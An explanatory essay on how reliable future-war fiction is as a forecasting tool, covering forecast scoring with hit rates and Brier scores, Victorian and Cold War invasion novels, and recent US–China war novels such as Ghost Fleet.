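# How reliable is narrative fiction as a forecasting tool for military and strategic AI?

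## What fiction is asked to do, and how its reliability can be measured

Narrative forecasting uses a story, with characters, causes and a sequence of events, to describe what the future may hold. Armed forces have reason to try it because they buy ships and write doctrine for wars that may be decades away, and artificial intelligence (AI) is changing those wars in ways that have few close historical precedents. Interest is currently high. In February 2026 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced, in *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology*, a collection of stories set as far ahead as 2122, some of them about wars between autonomous machines. In the same week Defense One (2026), an American military news site, launched a monthly column of short fiction about future conflict.

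Whether such stories are reliable depends on what they are for, and their makers describe more than one purpose. This section first explains what a story is and how it differs from the other things planners call forecasts.

### One event in four forms

Take an invented event: small boats steered by AI, with no human operator, sink a warship in harbour.

A novelist might put it like this. Lieutenant Reid counts eleven wakes on the harbour camera before it goes dark. She orders the jammers on. They have no effect, because nobody is steering the boats and there is no signal to jam, and the frigate sinks four minutes later.

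August Cole, a former defence reporter, and P.W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, use the terms FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", and "useful fiction" for stories based on cited research and meant to inform policy. A FICINT version would keep the scene and add endnotes on a naval drone already in service, a published test of swarming software, and an audit of harbour defences.

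A scenario leaves out characters like the lieutenant and describes only the situation, as in "By the mid-2030s cheap autonomous boats have made harbours unsafe, and navies keep their large ships at sea." It covers one possible future, usually without a probability, and is normally one of a set. The Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), tells British civil servants to cross two uncertainties on a matrix, which gives four plausible worlds to test a policy against. The method in Dstl's *Unfogging the Future* (2021) starts from a baseline future, stretches its assumptions to get alternatives, and then overturns the assumption that seemed most stable to get a "wild card".

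The last of the four is a probability forecast: "There is a 5% chance that by 31 December 2029 boats operating without a human controller will sink a crewed warship, as confirmed by the government that owned it." It is the dullest, but the only one that anybody can score as written. However, it leaves out the useless jammers, which may be the detail a harbour commander most needs.

### The rules of FICINT

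Cole and Singer set out their rules in a 2020 article, *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*. A story must take place in the real world, with people who behave realistically and plans that go wrong. It can contain no "vaporware", so every technology must already exist or be in development. It must look no more than a generation or two ahead, because beyond that change could go in too many directions. Dstl's stories set in 2122 would fail this test. Writers must also do the research they would do for nonfiction, and cite it. As a counterexample, Cole and Singer give the Hollywood writers the CIA consulted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, who knew nothing about al-Qaeda and suggested film plots.

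These rules affect any later scoring of the book's predictions. If a writer may use only machines that already exist in a laboratory, many of them will probably appear outside it within twenty years, and the book will be credited with correct predictions about hardware whether or not its war ever starts. The rules do much less to make its political predictions reliable, because an endnote can show that a weapon exists but not that a government will decide to use it.

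Cole and Singer write that FICINT can sometimes predict and sometimes explain, and that its value may lie in what it prevents, since a vivid warning might keep the imagined outcome from coming true. Elsewhere they say prediction is not their aim. In the preface they wrote for Britain's Ministry of Defence in *Stories From Tomorrow*, Singer and Cole (2021) say that no story in the book is meant as a prediction, or even as the most likely future. Singer made the same point when the Defense One column began. On War Room's *FICINT*, a US Army War College podcast, Cole said, "I don't write science fiction so I can predict the future". In *Engaging the Future*, a 2018 talk to a US Army conference, the science fiction writer Andrew Liptak went further and called the genre's record at prediction terrible.

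The denials appear sincere, but they do not settle the matter. In the 2020 article, Cole and Singer also write that they are "confident in that projection" of the AI and robotics in their novel *Burn-In*, because every mention carries a citation. A general who reads a story with endnotes will surely take it as some kind of claim about what is likely, since the endnotes would have little point if the story were no likelier than pure fantasy.

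### Accuracy, imagination and influence

Defenders of military fiction tend to conflate three claims. The accuracy claim is that events go roughly as the writers described. The imagination claim is that planners who read stories consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed. The influence claim is that stories get people to act. Each could be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

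To test fiction as a forecasting tool, a researcher would gather stories without regard to whether they came true, turn their plots into questions about what would happen by a given date, and compare the stories' accuracy with that of an uninformed guesser.

Dstl mostly appeals to imagination. Tim Dafforn, chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, argues there that planners who prepare only for what seems likely today will be blindsided. A story can serve this purpose even if it turns out to be wrong. A fair test would give one group of planners a story and another group a plain report of the same research, then count the distinct contingencies each group listed. Some years later, one could check the lists against policy surprises, meaning decisions by governments, courts or companies that planners had not considered. The test needs the plain report because anyone who spends an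 afternoon thinking about the future will probably list more contingencies.

Fiction is also used to influence policy. The stated goal of Cole and Singer's company, Useful Fiction, is "to drive change", and they report that their 2015 novel *Ghost Fleet* had more effect on policy than anything else they had written. Evidence of influence would be a budget, an order or an inquiry that changed because officials read the story, or an experiment that assigns readers at random and measures what they do next. Such influence would not show that the story was accurate, because officials can also act on a frightening story that is wrong.

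A story's influence can also distort measurements of its accuracy. If a warning works, the disaster does not happen and the story is counted as a wrong prediction. If a story helps bring about what it describes, it can't simply be counted as a correct one. Neal Stephenson described a "metaverse" in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, and Mark Zuckerberg's company Meta later built something very like it. According to *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, Stephenson partly foresaw this and partly gave people the idea.

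### Hit rates and base rates

The simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of checkable predictions that came true. Meteorologists have known since 1884 that forecasts can have a high hit rate without any skill. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J.P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts over three months and got 96.6% of them right. Within two months of Finley's publication, G.K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

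Finley's 96.6% didn't measure skill because it counted easy and hard forecasts as though they were equally difficult. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so the base rate, or how often events of a given kind happen, was 1.8%. Gilbert corrected for this by subtracting the hits expected by chance. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes, and 28 occurred. Making 100 tornado forecasts at random would produce an average of 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, on 123 occasions. Subtracting the chance hits from both the 28 and the 123 gives (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8), or 0.216. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so Finley did have skill.

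### Scoring an invented plot

Probabilities allow a finer measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. MacKay's introductory *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Published scores need care because the scale varies. MacKay flips the sign so that higher is better, and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gives a version that runs from 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

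Suppose a novel published at the end of 2026 is set in 2029. In the novel, Congress is paying for uncrewed naval boats, a European government blames a foreign state for a cyberattack on its railways, and armies use AI to pick out targets. No treaty against autonomous weapons is in force, and one October night a swarm of boats with no human operator sinks a frigate at anchor. A critic turns these events into five questions, all closing on 31 December 2029, and asks the novelist for the probability of each. Every number and outcome below is invented.

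| Question | Novelist | Base rate | Outcome | Novelist's squared gap | Base-rate squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the latest US defence budget fund uncrewed naval vessels? | 95% | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Has a European government blamed a foreign state for a cyberattack on transport? | 95% | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Has an army confirmed using AI to identify targets in combat? | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
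| Is the world still without a treaty in force banning autonomous weapons? | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Have boats with no human controller sunk a crewed warship? | 60% | 5% | No | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.077** | **0.0055** |

Four of the five events in the plot came true, a hit rate of 80%, but anyone who read a newspaper in 2026 would have predicted those four, and the one that didn't happen is the event the book is about. The problem is also hard to see from the Brier score alone, since 0.077 looks very good next to 0.25. It is clear only in the last column, where a forecaster who hadn't read the novel and gave the base rate for every event scored fourteen times better.

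One remedy is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. The adjusted Brier score in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this, then shifts the scale so that a forecaster who always answers 50% still scores 0.25. In the example, the novelist scores 0.0715 worse after the subtraction than someone with no special knowledge.

An average Brier score could understate the skill of a novelist who foresaw a rare event, and novelists deal mostly in rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a person who correctly gives the base rate *b* expects a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for a 5% event, so even perfect foresight of rare events can improve the average very little. They imagine 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about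 rare events. A forecaster who calls every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events but brings the coin-toss score down to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. It therefore makes sense to report the rare questions separately.

### One great hit

If the boats had sunk the frigate instead, the novelist's score would have improved to 0.037, the base-rate forecaster's would have worsened to 0.186, and the book would be famous. But the novelist could have been lucky. If twenty novelists each wrote about a different event that had a 5% chance of happening, on average one of them would be right without knowing anything. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor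 judgment, because people who habitually make wild forecasts are the most likely to get one right. They studied three years of experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts celebrated for a correct forecast that went against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

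Separating skill from luck takes far more forecasting questions than a novel is likely to supply. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points with an imaginary one who knows the true probabilities. When the true probabilities are near 50%, the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of scoring better after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

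Five questions from one plot also provide less evidence of reliability than five separate ones, because their answers depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks a winner for an election and bases every other answer on that guess, which gives very good results half the time and very bad ones the other half. A novelist has to do something similar, since a plot can follow only one branch. The complete plot also can't be more likely than its least likely event. If the five events above were independent, the complete plot would have a probability of 44% by the novelist's own numbers and below 4% by the base rates. Readers often feel that added detail makes a story more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

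### Choosing the stories afterwards

If only the 28 of Finley's 1884 forecasts that came just before a tornado had survived, he would look infallible. Hindsight selection has the same effect on fiction, since people examine an old story because they already know that it came true. The introduction to Singer and Cole's collection, by Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, is an example. It credits science fiction writers with predicting the internet, mobile phones, the electric submarine and driverless cars, although the preface a page or two later disclaims prediction. McLean does not count what the same writers got wrong. Liptak gives a few examples of such errors, including moon bases, flying cars and a number of imminent wars between major powers.

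Hindsight can bias the questions used to test fiction as well as the choice of stories. When researchers write forecasting questions afterwards from news reports, the questions tend to be about things that happened, because newspapers seldom report that an event didn't occur. On one such set, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort questions into yes and no, could get over 80% right. A critic who asks whether the author of an old novel foresaw drones has the same problem, because the critic already knows that drones exist. To guard against this, researchers can first choose the stories by period, publisher or prize, then draw the questions from the text alone, including questions about predictions that proved wrong.

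## The record of future-war novels from 1871 to the Cold War

Stories about the next great war became a popular genre in 1871, and writers kept trying to describe that war until it came in 1914. In *Future-War Fiction*, the literary historian I.F. Clarke (1997) puts the total for those years at 400 or more stories in English, French and German. Clarke collected them by subject and date and included the forgotten ones, so his survey mostly avoids hindsight selection.

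### What most of the writers expected

Clarke finds that about two-thirds of the stories stay close to the political and military facts of their day, usually because the writer wanted a bigger army or more ships. Even so, the writers expected a short and reasonably humane war, fought with conventional weapons and without immense casualties. Clarke concludes that those who described a coming war between Britain and Germany "failed entirely to foresee" how armies and navies would fight it. Soldiers did no better. Clarke's earlier survey, *Forecasts of Warfare in Fiction 1803–1914* (1967), quotes Lord French, who commanded the British forces in 1914, admitting that neither his own campaigns nor "a close study of the new conditions" had led him to expect a war of positions, in which armies face each other from fixed lines.

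The writers also tended to get Britain's allies and enemies wrong. *Have academic studies of Victorian and Edwardian invasion literature significantly under represented the importance of Russia* (2020) examines 37 stories in which Britain fights Russia. France is Russia's ally in 22 of them, and in those from before 1900 Germany is often Britain's. In 1914 Britain went to war beside France and Russia, against Germany. French writers could make a similar mistake. Émile Driant, an army officer who wrote about a dozen future-war novels, had France fighting Germany in 1888, but in 1902 he devoted 1,192 pages to Britain's total defeat. He died fighting the Germans at Verdun in 1916, when Britain was France's ally.

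In *'They got it all wrong!'* (2023), the historian Jorit Wintjes argues that the genre deserves a better reputation. He sets most science fiction aside and looks at stories written to influence political arguments of the day. In Louis Tracy's *The Final War* (1896), a German army of more than 200,000 attacks a British and American bridgehead at Stralsund after a long bombardment. The men walk into machine-gun fire, suffer close to 50,000 casualties that day and gain nothing. In a story by the bestselling thriller writer William Le Queux, the British army loses 20,000 of its 50,000 men in one day's fighting for Birmingham. Wintjes concludes that the writers got most of the key things right, including firepower, mass casualties and the destruction of towns. Their main error was the length of the war, which they seldom put above a year.

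Clarke and Wintjes disagree less than they seem to, because they judge the writers on different things. Clarke finds that they did not foresee a new kind of warfare, while Wintjes finds that many of them understood what modern weapons do to infantry, although he is most confident that their descriptions match the early stages of the war. Neither has counted correct and incorrect predictions across the whole list, so there is no hit rate for the genre.

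Wintjes also calls the novelists' success far from surprising, because they modelled their battles on press reports of recent wars, above all the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Someone who simply assumed that the next war would be like the last one with newer guns might have done about as well, and the novels should be judged against that baseline.

### Five imagined wars

George Chesney, a lieutenant-colonel of engineers, wrote *The Battle of Dorking* just after the German victory over France. According to *Before and After The Battle of Dorking* (Clarke, 1997), he told the publisher John Blackwood in February 1871 that a tale of a successful invasion would be "a useful way of bringing home to the country" the need to reorganise the army. In the story, German-speaking troops defeat a neglected British fleet, land on the south coast and rout an army padded out with half-trained volunteers.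 *The Historical Background* (The Riddle of the Sands), from a website about invasion literature, says that the story ends with Germany taking control of Britain and disbanding the empire. No such invasion happened. Chesney correctly identified Germany as the power Britain would fight in its next great European war, but that war was 43 years away, and Germany was not a difficult guess because its army had just defeated France.

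*The Great War of 189–* has a better claim to foresight. Rear-Admiral Philip Colomb wrote it in 1892 for an illustrated magazine, with a team that included two journalists who had reported for *The Times*. It opens with an attempt to assassinate Prince Ferdinand of Bulgaria. Serbia attacks Bulgaria, Austria-Hungary occupies Belgrade, and Russia seizes Bulgarian ports. Germany then mobilises in support of Austria-Hungary, and France declares war on Germany. This is quite close to what happened in the summer of 1914 after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. But Clarke points out that people generally expected the great war to start in the Balkans, and in the story Britain eventually fights against France and Russia, its allies in 1914.

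Colomb's novel predicts the fighting much less accurately. Most battles last a day, cavalry make grand charges, and the war ends by Christmas. Clarke adds that the combatants behave like gentlemen. However, Wintjes found that the same book has a Russian airship bombing the port of Varna to terrorise its inhabitants, about twenty years before German airships bombed London. A score for the novel's technology would therefore depend on whether Clarke or Wintjes wrote the questions.

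H.G. Wells predicted machines much more reliably than their consequences. His story "The Land Ironclads" (1903) has armoured vehicles crossing trenches thirteen years before the first tanks did so, and in *The War in the Air* (1908) an air fleet devastates New York. In *The World Set Free* (1914) he described and named the atomic bomb. *There Will Be War!* (Gray, 1994) notes that Wells put the first artificial radioactivity in 1933, about when Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie produced it, and a nuclear war in 1956. But in the 1908 book air war brings down civilisation, and in the 1914 book atomic war brings world peace. The bombing of 1939–45 led to neither outcome.

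Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, came closest to describing a whole campaign in advance. In *The Great Pacific War* (1925), Japan's military chiefs try to dominate China, come into conflict with the United States and attack without declaring war. They block the Panama Canal, destroy the American squadron in the Philippines, seize Guam and land on the island of Luzon at Lingayen Gulf and Lamon Bay. A rash American advance towards Japan fails, but the Americans then cross the Pacific island by island and win. In December 1941 Japanese troops took Guam and landed at both places on Luzon, and American forces later returned by way of the islands.

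Bywater's admirers sometimes claim too much. The toll of the novel's first battle, "upwards of 2,500", is surely close to Pearl Harbor's only by coincidence, since Bywater's sailors die off the Philippines, mostly under naval gunfire. HistoryNet, a popular history site, gives 2,638 American casualties for Pearl Harbor and calls the similarity apparent clairvoyance. It also acknowledges his worst mistake, the belief that big guns would still decide battles at sea. In the climactic action near the island of Yap, a hundred aircraft shoot each other down and the battleships decide the outcome. Japan gives up after an air raid on Tokyo in which the bombs contain leaflets. The novel's war also begins in 1931, ten years early.

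The war in General Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War* (1978) never took place, so its battles can't be scored, but the events leading up to it can be checked against history. The Christian Science Monitor's *World War III; A novel warning* summarizes them as pro-Soviet coups in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, followed by a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. None of these events happened. In the novel, the Soviet bloc then attacks West Germany in August 1985, and NATO barely holds. The Soviets destroy Birmingham with a nuclear missile, the British and Americans destroy Minsk, and a coup in Moscow ends both the war and the Soviet empire.

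Michaels (2016), in *General Sir John Hackett's The Third World War*, found an early version of the novel among Hackett's papers. In it, Soviet-bloc forces reach the French border in as little as four days, and NATO recovers only with a landing like D-Day two years later. Retired American and West German generals told Hackett that this would undermine public confidence in the alliance, so he changed it. "The object of a cautionary tale is to make children behave better," he wrote in a letter quoted by the historian Adam Seipp in War Room. Wavell Room (2020), a British defence site, calls the book politically motivated propaganda from the 1970s argument over détente. Hackett changed who won the battle for the sake of morale, so the book is not much of a forecast, whatever its merits as a warning.

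The Soviet Union collapses in every draft of Hackett's novel, even those without nuclear weapons. His Soviet leaders go to war because they fear that internal weakness will eventually destroy their state. The Soviet Union did break up in 1991, so Hackett was right about the weakness but wrong to expect its leaders to go to war over it.

The table grades the five cases against the wars that followed. The grades are rough, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

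| Work | Technology | Tactics | Politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Battle of Dorking* | Miss: Germany never gained command of the sea | Untested: no invasion | Partial: right enemy, 43 years early | Miss |
| *The Great War of 189–* | Hit: bombing from airships | Miss: one-day battles, cavalry charges | Partial: right trigger, wrong allies | Miss: over by Christmas |
| Wells's war fiction | Hit: armoured vehicles, atomic bombs | Hit: air attacks on cities | Miss: world peace after atomic war | Miss: collapse of civilisation |
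| *The Great Pacific War* | Miss: big guns decide | Hit: surprise attack, landings, island-hopping | Partial: right enemies, ten years early | Partial: American victory, but a negotiated peace |
| *The Third World War* | Untested | Untested | Miss: no coups, no Soviet attack | Partial: Soviet collapse, but without a war |

None of the five predicted the outcome correctly. Their correct predictions were on different subjects, so a planner could not have relied on a simple rule such as trusting novelists on hardware and ignoring them on politics. Wells fits that rule, but Bywater was better on strategy than on weapons, and Colomb's best passage is about diplomacy. Michaels explains the weak political forecasts by arguing that writers of future wars focus on the battlefield and treat the war's causes, aims and limits as a distraction, although a contest between two weapons means little without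 that context.

The grades are also generous because they don't account for dates. Bywater's subtitle, *A History of the American-Japanese Campaign of 1931–1933*, gave an end date. A 1925 forecast that Japan would attack the United States by the end of 1933 would have been wrong, and so would most of the forecasts about the campaign.

### Bloch, and whether the story did the work

While Colomb and Wells were writing fiction, a Polish banker named Ivan Bloch spent about nine years studying rates of fire, ammunition supply and casualty lists from the wars since 1870. He published the results in Russia in 1897 as *The Future of War*, in six volumes. Bloch argued that modern rifles so favoured men behind cover that armies would have to dig in, and that hunger and bankruptcy would decide the outcome. The British general J.F.C. Fuller, whom Clarke quotes in *Forecasts of Warfare in Fiction 1803–1914*,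 called Bloch's description of battle "exact, for it is exactly as it was fought 17 years later".

Bloch's political forecast, that a great war had become impossible, was wrong. But he also predicted that if governments tried one anyway, the catastrophe would destroy all existing political organisations. The war of 1914–18 brought down four empires, so this second forecast overstated the destruction but was far closer than a forecast that the war would end by Christmas.

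Bloch is as much a selected case as Wells, and comparing the best analyst with the average novelist does not show that analysis forecasts better than fiction. Clarke quotes two non-fiction writers who forecast badly. An instructor at West Point wrote in 1901 that wars between civilised nations would be short, and the French scientist Charles Richet expected in 1892 that terrible new weapons would make war impossible.

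Comparing fiction and non-fiction by the same author is fairer. Wells was better at predicting technology than politics in both. Zenko, in *Predicting Future War*, credits Wells's 1901 book of forecasts, *Anticipations*, with predicting military aeroplanes, telescopic rifle sights and generals who direct a vast front by telephone from far in the rear. But Clarke observes that Wells saw no connection between Germany's naval building programme and the danger of a European war, and that he expected a federation of white English-speaking peoples to run much of the world.

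Bywater's case supports the same conclusion. He set out his view of Japan's position in articles from 1920 onwards and in a non-fiction book, *Sea Power in the Pacific*, in 1921, before the novel came out. According to HistoryNet, he also used non-fiction to correct his mistake about air power, writing by the mid-1930s that Japan's opening blow would come from its aircraft carriers. A forecast like this is easier to revise in non-fiction than in a novel, where changing the first battle means rewriting the rest of the war.

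Writing the novel made Bywater work through a sequence of events. He used ships' real tonnages, armament and fuel ranges, and had to get each fleet across the ocean and supply it when it arrived, which let him show that a dash towards Japan would fail. This was the useful part of the book, and it was closer to a war game than to a novel. The textbook *Fleet Tactics and Naval Operations*, excerpted in the Isegoria blog post *The Great Pacific War* (2026), says it is only a slight exaggeration that he assembled most of the lessons that war-gamers at the US Naval War College took twenty years to learn. It classes his book as a forecast rather than fiction, because such books leave out the characters' conversations and thoughts.

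Storytelling probably made the forecasts of how wars end less reliable, because a novelist has to finish the war. Bywater used leaflets to end his, while Hackett and the American thriller writer Tom Clancy, in *Red Storm Rising*, both relied on a coup in the Kremlin. Michaels complains that writers too often build these scenarios around an end they have already chosen. Bloch was not telling a story, so he did not need an ending and could stop at a conditional statement.

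Fiction did better than Bloch on one point. Fuller praised Bloch but thought he had failed to see that armies already had the means to prevent a war of attrition, if they combined their weapons properly. Bloch drew his evidence from past wars, in which no such combination had appeared, whereas Wells needed no precedent to imagine his land ironclads. This is evidence for the claim about imagination, although it comes from one story that later events have made famous.

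### Picking the prophets

Historians now spend less time judging the accuracy of these books. The literary scholar Ailise Bulfin, in an abstract included in The Riddle of the Sands' *Essays & Journal Articles*, recounts that early researchers, especially Clarke, were particularly interested in whether the predictions had come true. More recent researchers read the stories as evidence of what people feared at the time.

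The objection to calling Wells and Bloch prophets is that only someone who already knew about the trenches and the bombers would pick those two authors out of several hundred books. A reader in 1910 would also have found books about French schemes to freeze the English Channel and a British civilian army on bicycles, with nothing to show that Wells's tanks were the serious suggestion.

Bywater's reputation shows how the search works. After *American Heritage* magazine ran an article on him in 1970, a newspaper editor remembered a story from an old magazine for boys in which Japan seizes Honolulu and Pearl Harbor. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor, 1899* (2024) said the story had "topped, in part" Bywater's predictions. HistoryNet mentions another Pacific war book, from 1909, in which Japan captures California, and about 20 imitations. With so many Japanese attacks in print, it isn't remarkable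 that one was on Hawaii. The same applies to dates. Sydney Eardley-Wilmot, a British naval officer, published *The Battle of the North Sea in 1914* in 1912, but among 400 stories at least one title was likely to name the right year.

Even if most future-war novels are wrong, the genre could still help planners forecast, provided they can tell which novels are right. If one book in 400 describes the coming war and planners can identify it, they lose only the time spent reading the other 399.

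An author's rank would have been a poor guide to a story's accuracy. In 1883 the French cartoonist Albert Robida drew an imagined war set in 1945 for a comic magazine, with armoured vehicles, bombers, flame-throwers, poison gas and germ weapons. Nine years later, Colomb's team of experts depicted cavalry charges. Endorsements and sales were also poor guides. Lord Roberts, the last Commander-in-Chief of the British Army, endorsed Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, which appeared in 27 languages, but the German invasion it described never happened.

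Expert reviewers also had trouble judging which forecasts to believe. When Hackett published a sequel in 1982, the military historian Jeffrey Record objected in *The Empire Disintegrates* that Soviet leaders would never start a war with forces as politically unreliable as those in the book. He suggested retitling it "The Wishful Musings of a Former NATO Commander". His objection to the war scenario was reasonable, but a reader who dismissed the whole book on his advice would also have dismissed its forecast of the Soviet Union's collapse, nine years before it happened.

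Naval officers seem to have done better with Bywater. HistoryNet reports that both navies read him closely and that many senior American officers thought him a prophet. The account is admiring but plausible, because a naval staff could check his argument with a chart and a table of fuel ranges. Officers had no similar way to check whether Japan would surrender after a leaflet raid.

The best example supporting the reply is the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's *The World Set Free* by 1932. Gray reports that the novel started him thinking about nuclear energy, and that within a few years he had worked out how a chain reaction would behave. When he heard in the winter of 1938–39 that German chemists had split the uranium atom, Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real to me", he later said. But Szilard is only one reader, and he is famous because the bomb worked. He could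 also do the physics, and the novel alerted him to a possibility that an experiment later confirmed.

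## Recent novels of a war between the United States and China

Between 2015 and 2023, writers with military or defence backgrounds published three popular novels about a war between the United States and China. No such war has happened, so nobody can have chosen these books for describing it correctly, as later readers did with Bywater's, and nobody can yet judge the accuracy of their battles. Events can test only their predictions about what comes before the fighting, such as the weapons, the alliances and the politics that lead to war.

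### Three plots

*Ghost Fleet* (2015), by Singer and Cole, opens with a surprise attack in which China, with Russia's help, takes control of space, disables American weapons with malware hidden in their microchips, sinks much of the US Pacific Fleet and occupies Hawaii. Surviving Marines start an insurgency on the islands, while the Navy brings old ships out of storage and refits the destroyer USS *Zumwalt*, which carries an electromagnetic railgun. The *Zumwalt* leads a task force back to Hawaii, and the story ends when its railgun hits the target that effectively decides the war.

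A reader can check many of the novel's details. It depicts drone swarms, uncrewed submarines, augmented-reality glasses, 3D-printed spare parts, armed action by private space companies and a Chinese method of finding nuclear missile submarines at sea. Several crises lead to the war. A second war in Timor turns Indonesia into a failed state, a radioactive "dirty bomb" goes off in the Saudi city of Dhahran and raises oil prices, and a group called the Directorate replaces the Chinese Communist Party.

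*2034* (2021) is by Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe. It begins with a cyberattack on American warships in the South China Sea and, on the same day, the electronic hijacking of an American F-35 fighter in Iran. Leaders in Washington and Beijing repeatedly misjudge each other until both sides use nuclear weapons, and India intervenes by force to stop them. The book has few gadgets, and much of it takes place in embassies and conference rooms. Its main checkable claims are that China will be able to blind a fleet electronically and that a limited clash at sea will become a nuclear war.

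In *White Sun War* (2023), by the retired Australian major general Mick Ryan, China invades Taiwan in 2028 under cover of a military exercise, while the United States is preoccupied with domestic turmoil. American soldiers and Marines already on the island join the fight. The United States wins a decisive battle with technology it has held in reserve, but the epilogue reveals that Taiwan was only the opening campaign of a much larger war. The novel's military technology includes Chinese ground robots called "beetles", autonomous aircraft that fly as wingmen to piloted ones, and quantum encryption. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, the US Air Force colonel Mark Jacobsen finds this the most realistic of the three novels, because allies behave as one would expect and leaders on both sides worry about politics at home.

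Ryan's novel and the one by Ackerman and Stavridis date their wars, so readers can check the first in about two years and the second in about eight. If neither war happens, both books will have been wrong as forecasts, even if they worked as warnings. Only *Ghost Fleet* is old enough to compare with a decade of events.

### The authors' own review

In September 2025 the national security site War on the Rocks asked which of *Ghost Fleet*'s predictions were most prescient and which had not developed as expected. Singer and Cole (2025), in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, answered mostly with successes. They recall that when they started work in 2012, American planners were focused on terrorism and insurgency, still hoped to make China a partner, and ignored or glossed over cyber weapons, weak defence supply chains and increasingly autonomous drones, all of which have since become mainstream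 concerns. Their list of "Ghost Fleet moments" includes closer military ties between China and Russia, the Navy's retirement of its railgun "too early", and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire who inserts himself into national security, a description that fits Elon Musk.

They name no prediction that failed. The table below therefore adds several of the novel's other expectations.

| In the novel | By late 2026 | Result |
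|---|---|---|
| China and Russia attack the United States together | Closer military ties, but no joint war | Trend right, event untested |
| Sabotaged microchips disable American weapons | An insecure supply chain, but no such attack | Weakness right, attack untested |
| Drones are common and increasingly autonomous | They are | Right |
| A space-minded billionaire joins the war effort | Musk's companies work for the US military | Right in outline |
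| A ship's railgun wins the decisive battle | No US warship carries a railgun | Wrong so far |
| The Communist Party has lost power in China | It still governs | Wrong so far |
| Indonesia has collapsed | It has not | Wrong so far |
| A dirty bomb has exploded in Dhahran | None has | Wrong so far |

These eight items are a small sample from a novel with nearly 400 endnotes, and "so far" is generous to a book set at no fixed date in the near future. The authors say they were thinking about the 20 years after 2012, which would end in 2032. In this sample, the novel was right about trends that were already under way in 2015 and continued, but wrong about particular events, several of which the plot needed to start the war.

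Some of those trends were easy to see. Singer had already worked out that drones would matter by 2009, when he published *Wired for War*, a well-regarded non-fiction book on military robots. When *Ghost Fleet* came out, The Diplomat's *Can Fiction Predict the Future of Warfare?* pointed out that American relations with both China and Russia had been getting worse for months, and that the book fitted Clarke's finding that future-war stories multiply in times of crisis. As for the supply chain, the authors' evidence is that the United States still hasn't fixed it, which amounts to a correct forecast of no change. They also cite Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American networks, but those hackers broke in from outside rather than activating malware built into weapons.

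*Ghost Fleet* deserves more credit for anticipating the rivalry with China. Jacobsen notes that in 2015 the official US National Security Strategy still welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China". He thinks the novel's greatest contribution may have been to spread the idea that a war with China was possible and needed preparation. An official who relied on the government's published view would have predicted the rivalry less well than one who read *Ghost Fleet*. But Jacobsen also describes a strong push in Washington at the time to carry out the "pivot" to Asia that President Obama had announced in 2011, so the novel was hardly alone in taking the rivalry seriously.

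Singer and Cole admit that they left a large gap because they had no room for the effect of information warfare and political division inside America. The novel has a few traces of both. A security guard at a port films the start of the war on his phone, so his followers know about it while cyberattacks keep leaders in Washington from finding out. A movement of isolationist politicians under foreign influence would accept defeat, and Singer and Cole commissioned a mock propaganda poster for it. They would now include far more. Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election only a year after the novel was published, and an officer who had used the novel to set priorities would have focused on microchips that year instead of election interference.

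Major Brent Ziarnick noticed part of the gap early on, in a review of *Ghost Fleet* for the Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He objected that in the novel a foreign power occupies an entire American state, yet this causes almost no ethnic tension at home, apart from a few racist sailors. He contrasted this with the internment of Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor.

### The railgun

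The railgun is the best test of the novel's technology, because the last battle depends on it. A railgun uses electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge to fire a projectile at very high speed. Its rounds are smaller and cheaper than missiles, so a ship could carry many more of them and fire them at ships, targets on land and perhaps incoming missiles. An admiral in the book says, "A working electromagnetic railgun will be a game-changer for the fleet."

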